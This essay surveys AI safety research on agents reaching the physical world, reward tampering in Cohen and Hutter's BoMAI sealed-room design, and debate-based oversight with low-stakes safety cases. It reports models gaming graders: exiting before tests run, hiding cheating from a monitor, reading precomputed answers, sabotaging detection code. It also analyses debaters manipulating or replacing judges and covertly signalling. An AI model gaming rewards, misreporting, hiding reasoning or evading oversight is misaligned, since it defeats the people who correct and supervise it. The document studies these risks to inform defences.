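Claude, Anthropic's AI model, learns about the physical world through text and images, and the company acknowledges that the model's spatial and physical reasoning still requires "expert oversight". At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude mistook errors caused by foaming samples for software bugs until researchers corrected it. But Anthropic's announcement describes no step at which a person must approve a command before a device carries it out. It advertises autonomous, round-the-clock experiments, and agents can package commands into code that runs faster than they can reason. In one test, Claude learned to align a laser by nudging it and watching the beam through a camera, then wrote a script that did the whole job with one command. A person who wanted to approve each movement would have to do so before the script ran.

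The standard alone doesn't give any model access to equipment. Somebody has to install the driver and connect the agent, and devices without a programmable interface stay out of reach. Such devices are becoming less common, however. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026, Fortune) quotes an Anthropic engineer who expects scientists to buy devices that work with AI out of the box. The standard also works with other companies' models, and Anthropic plans to make it open source. Anthropic couldn't withdraw the standard after that, though a device's owner could still unplug the device.

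Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for the safety of physical AI, distinguish AI that affects the physical world "only through human hands" from AI that acts on it directly. This distinction is useful for classifying how AI is deployed, but it won't always classify models, because the same copy of Claude could move from the first category to the second once someone installed a driver.

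### The robot dog

A second line of evidence concerns what a model can do with a machine it has never used. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, had to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly assigned four to work with Claude and four without it. Both teams started with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to the robot's camera and lidar (a sensor that maps its surroundings) and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to get the robot to find and retrieve the ball by itself.

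The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot, where the other team believed misleading information online and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. But the team without Claude was quicker at some later steps, and neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself. Only two teams took part, for a single day, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

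The people on Claude's team made the mistake of telling their robot to move at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything.

Before that August 2025 experiment, Anthropic had checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone. It couldn't, and got stuck connecting to the robot. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, in three trials. They left out the hand-held controller because the model couldn't hold it, and they didn't time a person steering the robot with the program the model wrote.

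| | Four tasks that both teams finished | All five timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not completed |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

The robot and its connections had hardly changed, and Anthropic had made no concerted effort to train its models for robotics, but the model had become better at using them. In August 2025, Claude couldn't operate the robot alone because it lacked the capability. Someone told this at the time could have mistaken it for a limit on access, and it was no longer true by June.

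Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People steering by hand had succeeded by watching the ball drift and correcting each push. Ilie and colleagues note that the tasks didn't involve the harder, low-level parts of robotics, such as working out how to drive the robot's joints. One of their researchers, who had more robotics experience than the volunteers, programmed a robot to fetch the ball autonomously. The team thinks current models very likely could too, with more time and supporting software.

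A researcher was also present throughout to plug in the laptop, type the first prompt, and approve commands and each move to the next task. It's hard to know how much protection the approvals offered. The model wrote 1,045 lines of code, and if that was the output of one twelve-minute run, checking all of it would have meant reading nearly ninety lines a minute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of approval to become a rubber stamp.

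### Money and hired hands

An agent without a robot or a laboratory can still have physical effects if it can buy things. Suppose a personal agent can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts its user connects. When it orders a product, warehouse workers pack it and a driver delivers it, and none of them need to know that software placed the order. Because the agent can also send email, it has the basic means to arrange for a plumber or a courier.

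How much an agent can do this way depends on which accounts it can use. One user's agent might have a shopping account with a saved card, and another's might have only a calendar. The user can disconnect an account, the bank can refuse a payment and the shop can cancel an order. But each of them first has to notice that something is wrong, and a bank has little reason to refuse an ordinary payment from a customer's own card.

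In at least one documented case, Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office by relying on people for the physical labour. This shows that a model can manage something physical without a robot. But it was the company's own experiment, which makes it very different from Yudkowsky's scenario of a stranger who doesn't know who is paying.

In all of these cases, people supplied the access by plugging in the laptop, installing the driver or doing the lifting. The results show how quickly the premise "it has no hands" can go out of date, but not that an AI can act reliably and independently in the physical world. They are also weak evidence about whether an AI could get physical access that nobody meant to give it. A more useful version of the premise would be dated and would list what the agent can do. For example, it might be that on 5 December 2026, a certain agent can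 read one plate reader, set the temperature of one incubator and spend up to $50 a week from one account, but cannot email anyone outside the company. A colleague could check every item in an afternoon, and would need to check again the next time someone connected a device.

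## A reward design that is proved safe inside a sealed room

An AI that can reach a laboratory or a bank account may also be able to reach the source of its own reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns to choose actions that increase it. Developers give high rewards for good work and hope that nothing else produces a higher one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether sufficiently capable learners would always find a way to get reward without doing the task.

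In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) expect that, by default, a reward-maximizing system would try to take over from the people around it. It could then give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence, which is more reward than any honest work would bring. In a later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) add that no designer can close every such loophole. But they also describe an exception, an algorithm called Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI. They prove a theorem about its safety, which depends on a locked room.

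### The room and the door

The computer running BoMAI sits in a room with a human operator. It has no connection to the outside and acts only by printing a limited amount of text on a screen. After each message, the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. For example, an operator who wants a cancer research plan might give a higher reward for a more convincing plan.

The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. BoMAI works in episodes, each with a fixed number of steps and a time limit. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and gives BoMAI a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The operator can then go out and use what they have learned. An operator later returns and starts the next episode, which locks the door again.

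BoMAI is "myopic" because it chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can still learn from all the earlier ones. This leads to a short argument about cause and effect:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode.
2. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens.
3. By then the episode is over, and all its rewards have been given out.
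4. So no effect on the outside world can raise the reward that BoMAI is maximising.

BoMAI might be able to persuade the operator to build it a robot army, but the army would arrive too late to increase its reward. The counterfactual oracle was also meant to gain nothing by influencing the world.

The operator judges the AI's work, since nobody knows how to write a program that scores a research agenda. Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that the operator is not a safety measure, but the operator's location does matter, and in their design the operator is locked in with the AI. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said that the usual AI box has "a massive hole" because the AI can talk to someone outside it.

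### A reward stored in silicon

The four steps show that influence outside the room is useless to BoMAI. But BoMAI plans using a learned model of the world, and if that model is wrong, BoMAI might still act as though outside influence were useful.

Cohen and colleagues found one way this could happen. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell. BoMAI could model its reward as either the number the operator typed or the number in the cell, and both models fit its history equally well if nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the second model, BoMAI might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that later alters the cell. Cohen said in an online discussion that he took months to notice the problem.

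The remedy is to lower BoMAI's initial confidence in such models. BoMAI represents each model as a simple idealised computer that predicts observations and rewards. This computer has unlimited memory between episodes but a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, during an episode. BoMAI's initial confidence in a model is proportional to β^ℓ, where the designers choose β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, each extra cell halves that confidence, and twenty extra cells reduce it by a factor of about a million.

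An accurate model can pause its simulation of the outside world while the door is closed and simulate the missed events afterwards, so during the episode it only has to simulate the room. A model in which BoMAI's actions change the outside world in ways that alter the current episode's reward has to simulate both during the episode. It should therefore need more memory cells and start with much less prior weight. BoMAI plans with the single model that is most probable given everything it has observed.

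### What the theorem proves

The proof calls a model "benign" if, roughly, it doesn't predict that BoMAI can affect an episode's rewards by way of the outside world. It needs two formal assumptions:

- **Prior support.** The true description of the environment is among the models BoMAI considers, and the true behaviour of its human mentor, who appears below, is among the behaviours it considers.
- **Space requirements.** Any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model needs.

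The safety theorem can then be written as

lim(β→0) P[from some episode i₀ onwards, every model BoMAI plans with is benign] = 1.

The proof is by contradiction. BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes very accurate and, if β is small enough, very likely uses no more memory than the true model. By the second assumption, an accurate model that wasn't benign would have to use more memory than the true one, so the chosen model must be benign.

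A system can be harmless because it is useless, so Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses BoMAI's actions in some episodes. BoMAI calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability of doing so falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than any human, but they don't prove that.

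The second assumption is easier to doubt. The evidence for it comes from a public leaderboard of game-playing programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. Cohen and colleagues offer this only as a proof of concept, and it falls far short of showing that every dangerous model of a room and a planet takes more memory than every safe one.

The proof also depends on premises about hardware that no theorem could establish. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the room is designed to block "all known ways that information can traverse space". Someone could reasonably worry that a system much more intelligent than its designers might find a way they don't know about.

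### How long is "eventually"?

The word "asymptotically" in the title means that the result holds after enough episodes. The theorem guarantees nothing before episode i₀, and it doesn't give a value for i₀, which could be 10 or 10 billion. For any fixed β, the probability of ever reaching i₀ may also be less than 1. A smaller β raises that probability, but the heavier penalty on memory also counts against accurate models, so BoMAI may need more evidence before it adopts one.

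Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument about the early period. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that its reward stops when the door opens, since the mentor could easily demonstrate this. It should take much longer to learn enough about the outside world to make an elaborate plan there, because it never observes that world directly. That order of learning seems likely, but it depends on what BoMAI already knows and on what its operators tell it.

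In 2019 Cohen posted a draft of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* on a forum and offered cash prizes for good comments. One commenter argued that a guarantee in the limit is easier to get than it looks. Whenever BoMAI wrongly predicted that it could corrupt its memory and acted on that prediction, the outcome would count against the mistaken model, so it could make that mistake only a finite number of times. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem by trying something dangerous, learning from it and stopping. Cohen replied that his proof didn't depend on such trial and error, because it ensured that BoMAI would predict the results of dangerous actions correctly without testing them. He later replaced the assumptions in that draft, but the published theorem still permits a finite number of episodes in which BoMAI plans with a model that isn't benign, and one such episode could be enough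 for a catastrophe.

Nobody can run BoMAI. To make sure that the truth is among its hypotheses, it would have to consider an enormous number of them and simulate the entire world alongside many alternative worlds. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable". They hope it will guide practical designs, much as the theory of perfect play in board games came before programs that could play them well. Any practical version would need its own safety analysis, as Cohen acknowledged on the forum, because the approximations that make it run could invalidate the safety argument.

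### What the operator carries out of the room

BoMAI earns reward for satisfying the operator, who may be wrong. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the forum discussion that this would produce answers that look good to a human instead of answers that are good. He thought anyone relying on such a system would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

Wei Dai, another commenter, gave the example of an operator who lists some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI says yes, the operator will leave and BoMAI will get no reward for the rest of the episode. It therefore gets more reward by saying no, even if the operator is dying. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks that an operator can reward without leaving the room.

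His more general answer was that people can keep adjusting a system that poses no existential risk until it works. A cancer researcher could take a proposal away, test it, find it worthless and come back as a better judge. The operator could also ask for the strongest argument against an earlier answer, which is close to oversight by debate.

Dai then asked whether the system posed no existential risk. An AI that maximises the operator's approval might talk the operator into a world view that calls for being very generous to the AI. The operator might then leave the room and spread that view, although BoMAI had never aimed at this. Cohen thought that something as extreme as extinction was unlikely to happen without a system steering towards it. He suggested dividing the room in two, so that a second operator could watch the first for signs of hypnosis and end the episode. Dai answered that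 trying to block one form of manipulation after another would give the system more chances to hit on a catastrophic one.

Dai's objection doesn't affect the theorem, which is about whether BoMAI has a reason to seek power outside the room. The theorem doesn't cover damage that BoMAI has no reason to cause or avoid. Cohen had been calling the whole system "benign", but he used the more modest "unambitious" in the paper's title because that was what he had shown. He also awarded Dai $40 for pointing out a dangerous side effect.

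### Why an ordinary reward maximiser might tamper

Cohen and Hutter returned to the default case with the Oxford researcher Michael Osborne in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They argue that under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its own reward, with catastrophic results. In a summary for general readers in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

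The agent can explain its past rewards by either the number on the box or the number the camera recorded. It can test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will reject the first explanation. From then on, it can earn the most reward by making sure that the camera records a 1 for ever. Asteroids and meddling humans both threaten this, and the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera. The weakness is in the physical route by which the reward reaches the agent. A better description of the goal wouldn't help, because the box is already correct by definition.

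On Hear This Idea, Cohen went through the argument's six assumptions. He said the sealed room would probably break the fifth and a short enough horizon could break the fourth. The other entries in the last column follow from how BoMAI works.

| Assumption about the agent | What BoMAI's design does to it |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | Leaves it in place |
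| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of experiments | Weakens it, since BoMAI plans with one model and leaves exploration to the mentor |
| 3. It doesn't start out strongly biased against the "camera" kind of explanation | Tries to break it for routes through the outside world, by penalising memory |
| 4. Experiments cost it little | Weakens it, since an experiment uses up more of a short episode |
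| 5. Some available course of action would give it enough power to control its reward | Tries to break it with the sealed room |
| 6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that can be won | Leaves it in place |

Giving an agent a short horizon also assumes that it can't tamper with the clock. Cohen pointed out that an agent maximising its reward over the next hour might break the clock within an hour and a half, so that the signal ending the hour never arrives. The designers would then have to estimate how long it would take the agent to break the clock, which may be much less time than it would take to conquer the world.

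The best-known objection to this kind of argument is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. He doubts that reinforcement learning will produce such agents by default. Cohen's interviewer explained the idea by saying that training may be less like giving a dog treats and more like breeding from the best dog in each litter, where no dog needs to know it is being selected.

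Cohen replied by suggesting that they stop using the word "reward", which is Chalmers's method for verbal disputes. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win, and he thought these meant the same thing. He also argued that an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another needs some observation, such as the score, to learn what to aim for, and that it may be able to interfere with that observation. In a forum comment, Cohen added that advanced agents would probably have to test hypotheses about which events lead to reinforcement, or fail at certain tasks.

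Turner's essay covers methods that adjust a program directly according to its rewards, without using a model of the world to predict them. BoMAI and the agent with the camera predict their rewards and plan to increase them. Turner could be right about the first kind of system and Cohen about the second. They would still disagree about whether training the first kind for long enough, on hard enough tasks, tends to turn it into the second.

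### When tampering pays

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from either paper. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest work earns 0.7 a step, or 70 in total. An agent can instead spend the first 10 steps, unrewarded, on an attempt to tamper with its reward. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and every remaining step then earns 1. If it fails and nobody notices, the agent goes back to honest work for the remaining 90 steps. On average, tampering earns

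90p + 63(1 − p) = 63 + 27p.

This is more than 70 when p is above about 0.26. In an episode of 10,000 steps, the 10 lost steps hardly matter, so tampering gives a higher expected reward when p is above about 0.002.

If the operators notice every failed attempt and shut the agent down, failure earns nothing. Tampering in the shorter episode then earns 90p, so the agent gains by tampering only if p is above about 0.78. The table also covers an intermediate case where the operators notice half of the failures.

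| Failed attempts that lead to shutdown | Tampering pays in 100 steps if p is above | In 10,000 steps if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Half | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| All | 0.78 | 0.70 |

If nobody notices failures, a long enough episode makes tampering worthwhile at almost any chance of success, but if every failure means shutdown, the chance of success needed never falls below 0.7, however long the episode lasts. Episodes of 33 steps or fewer remove the incentive to tamper by themselves, because the agent can't make up for the 10 lost steps even if tampering is certain to work.

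BoMAI's closed door sets p to zero for any scheme that goes through the outside world. Such a scheme earns 63 in the shorter episode, and no horizon or gap in detection can make it earn more than honest work, which earns 70. But the door doesn't prevent schemes that work through the operator, who is inside. Flattering the operator into typing 1 every time may have a high chance of success and use up no steps.

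Cohen and Hutter have defended both the claim that reward maximisers tamper with their reward and the claim that the one in the sealed room does not. Both can be right, because the first claim applies to agents with a long horizon and some way to reach the source of their reward, whereas the agent in the sealed room stops receiving reward when the door opens.

The calculation treats p as fixed, which makes detection look more reassuring than it is. Cohen expects an advanced agent to foresee that people would shut it down for any visible tampering, so he concludes that it would avoid small schemes and choose one that left nobody able to intervene. Good detection may well keep the agent working honestly if no such scheme is within its reach, but otherwise it changes which plan the agent picks.

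### When the grader is within reach

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks such as programming, and the grader is often software close to the model's own work. The failures are usually called "reward hacking", a term that covers two kinds of behaviour. A model may tamper with its reward, or it may pass the test in an unintended way, such as by writing the expected answers into a program that is supposed to calculate them. Most known cases are closer to the second kind.

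Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, reported that a model in training at OpenAI learned to make its program quit before the tests had run, which the grader counted as a pass. This worked because the model's code could end the process meant to check it. A second model that read the first one's written reasoning caught many such hacks. But when the researchers also penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. In terms of the illustration, they had tried to penalise failure more heavily and had made failures harder to notice.

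In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR reported similar behaviour in tests of finished models. OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could see the scoring code. In one attempt, the model searched the running program for the correct answer, which the grader had already worked out, and submitted it.

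Access doesn't always lead to tampering. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an earlier Anthropic experiment, trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward code. The model edited the code in well under 1% of trials. This supports Turner's view that current models don't seek reward for its own sake, although even a small probability of tampering can matter in a system that runs millions of times.

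Reward hacking during training can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave an Anthropic model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked, and it learned to cheat. When later asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time, although its training had not rewarded sabotage.

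This result suggests that BoMAI's short horizon may be hard to copy. BoMAI considers only the current episode because its planning rule requires it to. Developers who train a language model on separate, individually scored tasks give the scoring a short horizon, but they can't infer from that what the model will pursue afterwards. They may also lack a sealed room, since several test environments in summer 2026 turned out to be connected to the real internet.

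## Oversight by debate, and the premise that no single mistake is fatal

The operator in Cohen's sealed room has to score answers that may be too difficult for one person to check. When Cohen suggested having the AI criticise its own earlier answers, Wei Dai replied that the AI would write its criticism to sound good too. The operator would then need a criticism of the criticism, and so on through an exponentially large tree of arguments. AI safety via debate, a proposal from the previous year, has AI systems search that tree for the person.

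### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this method in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems, which can be copies of the same model, each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors. Developers need the debates only for training, and afterwards they can ask the model a question and use its answer directly.

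In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge assesses this one line of argument instead of comparing all the possible destinations. If both debaters are good enough, that is sufficient, because either would have raised a stronger objection if there were one.

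The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting, but they explain how this could hold for a problem far too big for the judge. Suppose Alice states the number of primes below about a billion. She must also say how many are in the lower half, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one half-count is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime.

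They also prove that a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning an amount that grows fairly slowly with the size of the question, could settle any problem in PSPACE by watching perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By checking answers directly, the judge could settle only problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists think is much smaller. However, an honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, reduced this to a polynomial number and extended the method to AI systems that behave randomly.

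Irving and colleagues tried a small version of the game with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that had learned to recognise digits from a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. After a six-pixel debate, it identified 88.9% if the liar had to commit to one false answer at the start, and 74.4% if it didn't.

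The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if debaters can't falsify the evidence they reveal. This is an assumption about sensing, and here the software guaranteed it.

### A debater that replaces the judge

In the 2019 forum discussion, Dai asked Cohen whether debate, like BoMAI, would eventually leave a system with no reason to seek power in the outside world. Cohen answered "No!" He said that either debater has an incentive to get the operator to create another AI that takes over the world, replaces the operator and settles the debate in that debater's favour.

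This objection is about access. Even a judge who never accepted a false answer as true might build a dangerous AI from a debater's design, and that AI would then decide who won the debate.

Dai suggested putting the debaters and the judge in a room like BoMAI's, where opening the door ends the episode. Cohen replied that this would be almost the same as his own design if it also included two other parts of his draft, a human explorer (like the mentor in the published version) and a chamber that induces amnesia in the operator. He thought the debate might still be benign without the chamber, but he didn't know how to show it.

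The room still leaves the judge exposed to the debaters. Dai imagined a debater that is about to lose and tells the judge to stop reading because its opponent is hacking the judge's mind. The judge can't safely ask the opponent for a reply, because the accusation might be true. Cohen proposed that the judge stop reading and give the accuser a 25% chance of winning. Dai answered that a debater that really was attacking the judge would then win 75% of the time even when its opponent caught it.

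Cohen fell back on the assumption that misleading a judge is harder than exposing the attempt. Dai thought this assumed away a large class of weaknesses. Some software has bugs that let a single malformed message take over the computer. If people have similar weaknesses, the opposing debater can't protect the judge by arguing while the judge keeps reading.

Irving and colleagues had considered such attacks in 2018. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to take over a person's mind, and that Bob could win by pointing out what Alice was doing. They admitted this doesn't help if the first successful attack frees a misaligned AI. They also imagined Alice hacking the debate software so that both debaters win forever. Bob could again win by reporting her, but if he cared about later debates, he might do better by keeping quiet.

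### How often judges find the truth

Since then, most work on debate has been about whether the judge can find the truth. Two recent experiments with human judges compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 assessed factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

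Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. When judges voted in groups, with votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real gains, but even with only two answers to choose from, the best groups were wrong about a third of the time.

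AI judges matter too, because people can't judge every debate in a long training run. In tests by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from about 85% to 90% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that one reason for such differences is that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

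A skilled debater can also win over judges with style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters argue about who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing meant to stick with the judge. Among 369 human judges, these tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon may have a smaller effect, though a debater trained for thousands of rounds to win might have a larger one.

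*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested debate as a training method. A model wrote solutions to hard math problems, and a weaker model judged whether the final answers were right. In the debate version, the first model also played a critic that argued against each solution. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

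Without a critic, the solver learned to game the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. The solver trained with debate didn't do this, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

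But the critic also learned to game the judge. In early runs it won on almost every problem by writing at great length, until the researchers set limits of up to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. They also don't know whether the benefits extend to questions whose answers nobody can check.

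In all these experiments, the debaters could win only by getting a favourable verdict from the judge they were given. The results therefore provide little evidence about Cohen's objection, which concerns a debater that can get a different judge.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, come closer to it by treating the debate as a communication channel. They study a version in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the judge rejects a challenged report only if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance. The debater can nudge its reports up or down within that tolerance to pass the judge information about something else, and still win. Each nudge conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for persistent nudging reduces how much information the debater can pass this way, but doesn't eliminate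 it. Holland and colleagues measure only what the transcript conveys, whereas the danger in Cohen's example comes entirely from what the judge does next.

### When mistakes are cheap enough to correct

Judges make mistakes, so debate training can at best produce a system that is rarely wrong. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage one mistake can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system behaves badly in unfamiliar situations for a while, its developers can train it on those situations and the total harm stays small.

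He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the delay before retraining takes a decision into account, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

The average loss per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. Christiano has a proof only for a simple kind of training problem and argues informally that neural networks behave similarly. Both the proof and the argument depend on a correct training signal, which debate is supposed to provide.

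Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong, and its developers correct each kind of mistake within a week. Before the correction, it makes

10,000 × 7 × 0.001 = 70 errors.

If no error costs more than $1,000, the damage is at most $70,000, which a large company could treat as a running cost.

Now suppose the system can take an irreversible action that would cost a billion dollars. The ordinary errors would take about 274 years to do that much damage. If the chance came up once a week and the system made its mistakes at random, the expected loss would be a million dollars a week. A system that was looking for the chance would take it the first time, and retraining the system the following week wouldn't bring the money back. A tenfold cut in the error rate would reduce the ordinary losses to $7,000 a week but wouldn't stop such a system, because it would need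 to go wrong only once.

The low-stakes premise is therefore mainly about access. Christiano says it requires "all of the AI systems in the world" to be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people. A debater that could arrange for a new AI to replace its judge would break both conditions. The premise also requires good sensing, because developers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and they need records that the system hasn't altered to notice them.

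Christiano warns that a low-stakes world could still be dangerous. If every big change had to happen in thousands of tiny steps, an AI could make things worse one step at a time, and people might not understand any of the steps.

### A safety case with blank boxes

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) combined debate with the low-stakes premise in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, and they include Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal. They imagine an AI that is slightly better than people at AI research, working inside the company that built it, and ask what the company would have to show to call this safe.

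The proposal describes the system's access in detail. One copy of the system answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another copy, the agent, does research in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions, let it work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre. Debates about the agent's actions continue throughout, and the company keeps retraining the agent on the results. Before anyone uses the paper, it must also pass several debates about whether it is true.

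The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Retraining during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim is the low-stakes premise. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it could, as if the agent had chosen it to do so. Even then, they argue, the agent would need to take at least some number Z of bad actions to sabotage the research. The company then has to show that the agent is unlikely to take Z bad actions before the next reset.

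They don't give values for ε or Z, but made-up values show how much the chance of sabotage depends on the reset. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage needs 30 bad actions. An average run contains 10 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in four million. But if the agent could carry its progress across three runs, the average would be 30 and the chance would be about 52%.

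The errors also might not be independent. An agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and took 1,000 bad actions in the hundredth would have the same average error rate as one that took 10 in every run. Retraining during the hundredth run might stop the agent, but only if the debates caught the first bad actions.

The sketch states most of its premises openly, along with how well Buhl and colleagues can support them:

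| Premise | Kind | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't escape the datacentre or send out malicious code | Access | Assumes good security and leaves the detailed argument for later |
| Resets stop the agent from continuing a plan in the next run | Access | Part of the design, but the agent might interfere with the reset |
| Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Access | Would come from studying possible attacks |
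| Human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough | Sensing | Proposes trial debates, and expects this to be one of the hardest parts |
| The model isn't avoiding good strategies in training to keep them from being reinforced | Training | No reliable method yet |
| Small errors in the debaters' probabilities don't change the final answer | Mechanism | Left blank |

The fifth premise is about "exploration hacking". For instance, a model might never use certain strong counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. Its training could then look finished even though better play was still possible. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee against this a major gap. If the last premise fails, they expect their version of debate to give no answer, which would make it less useful but not unsafe.

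*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment because, unlike those in older industries, they rarely cover a system's whole life. Buhl and colleagues do identify one way their case could go out of date. Continued retraining might make the agent more capable, and so able to sabotage the research with fewer bad actions. The company would then need a new estimate of Z even if nobody had changed the datacentre.

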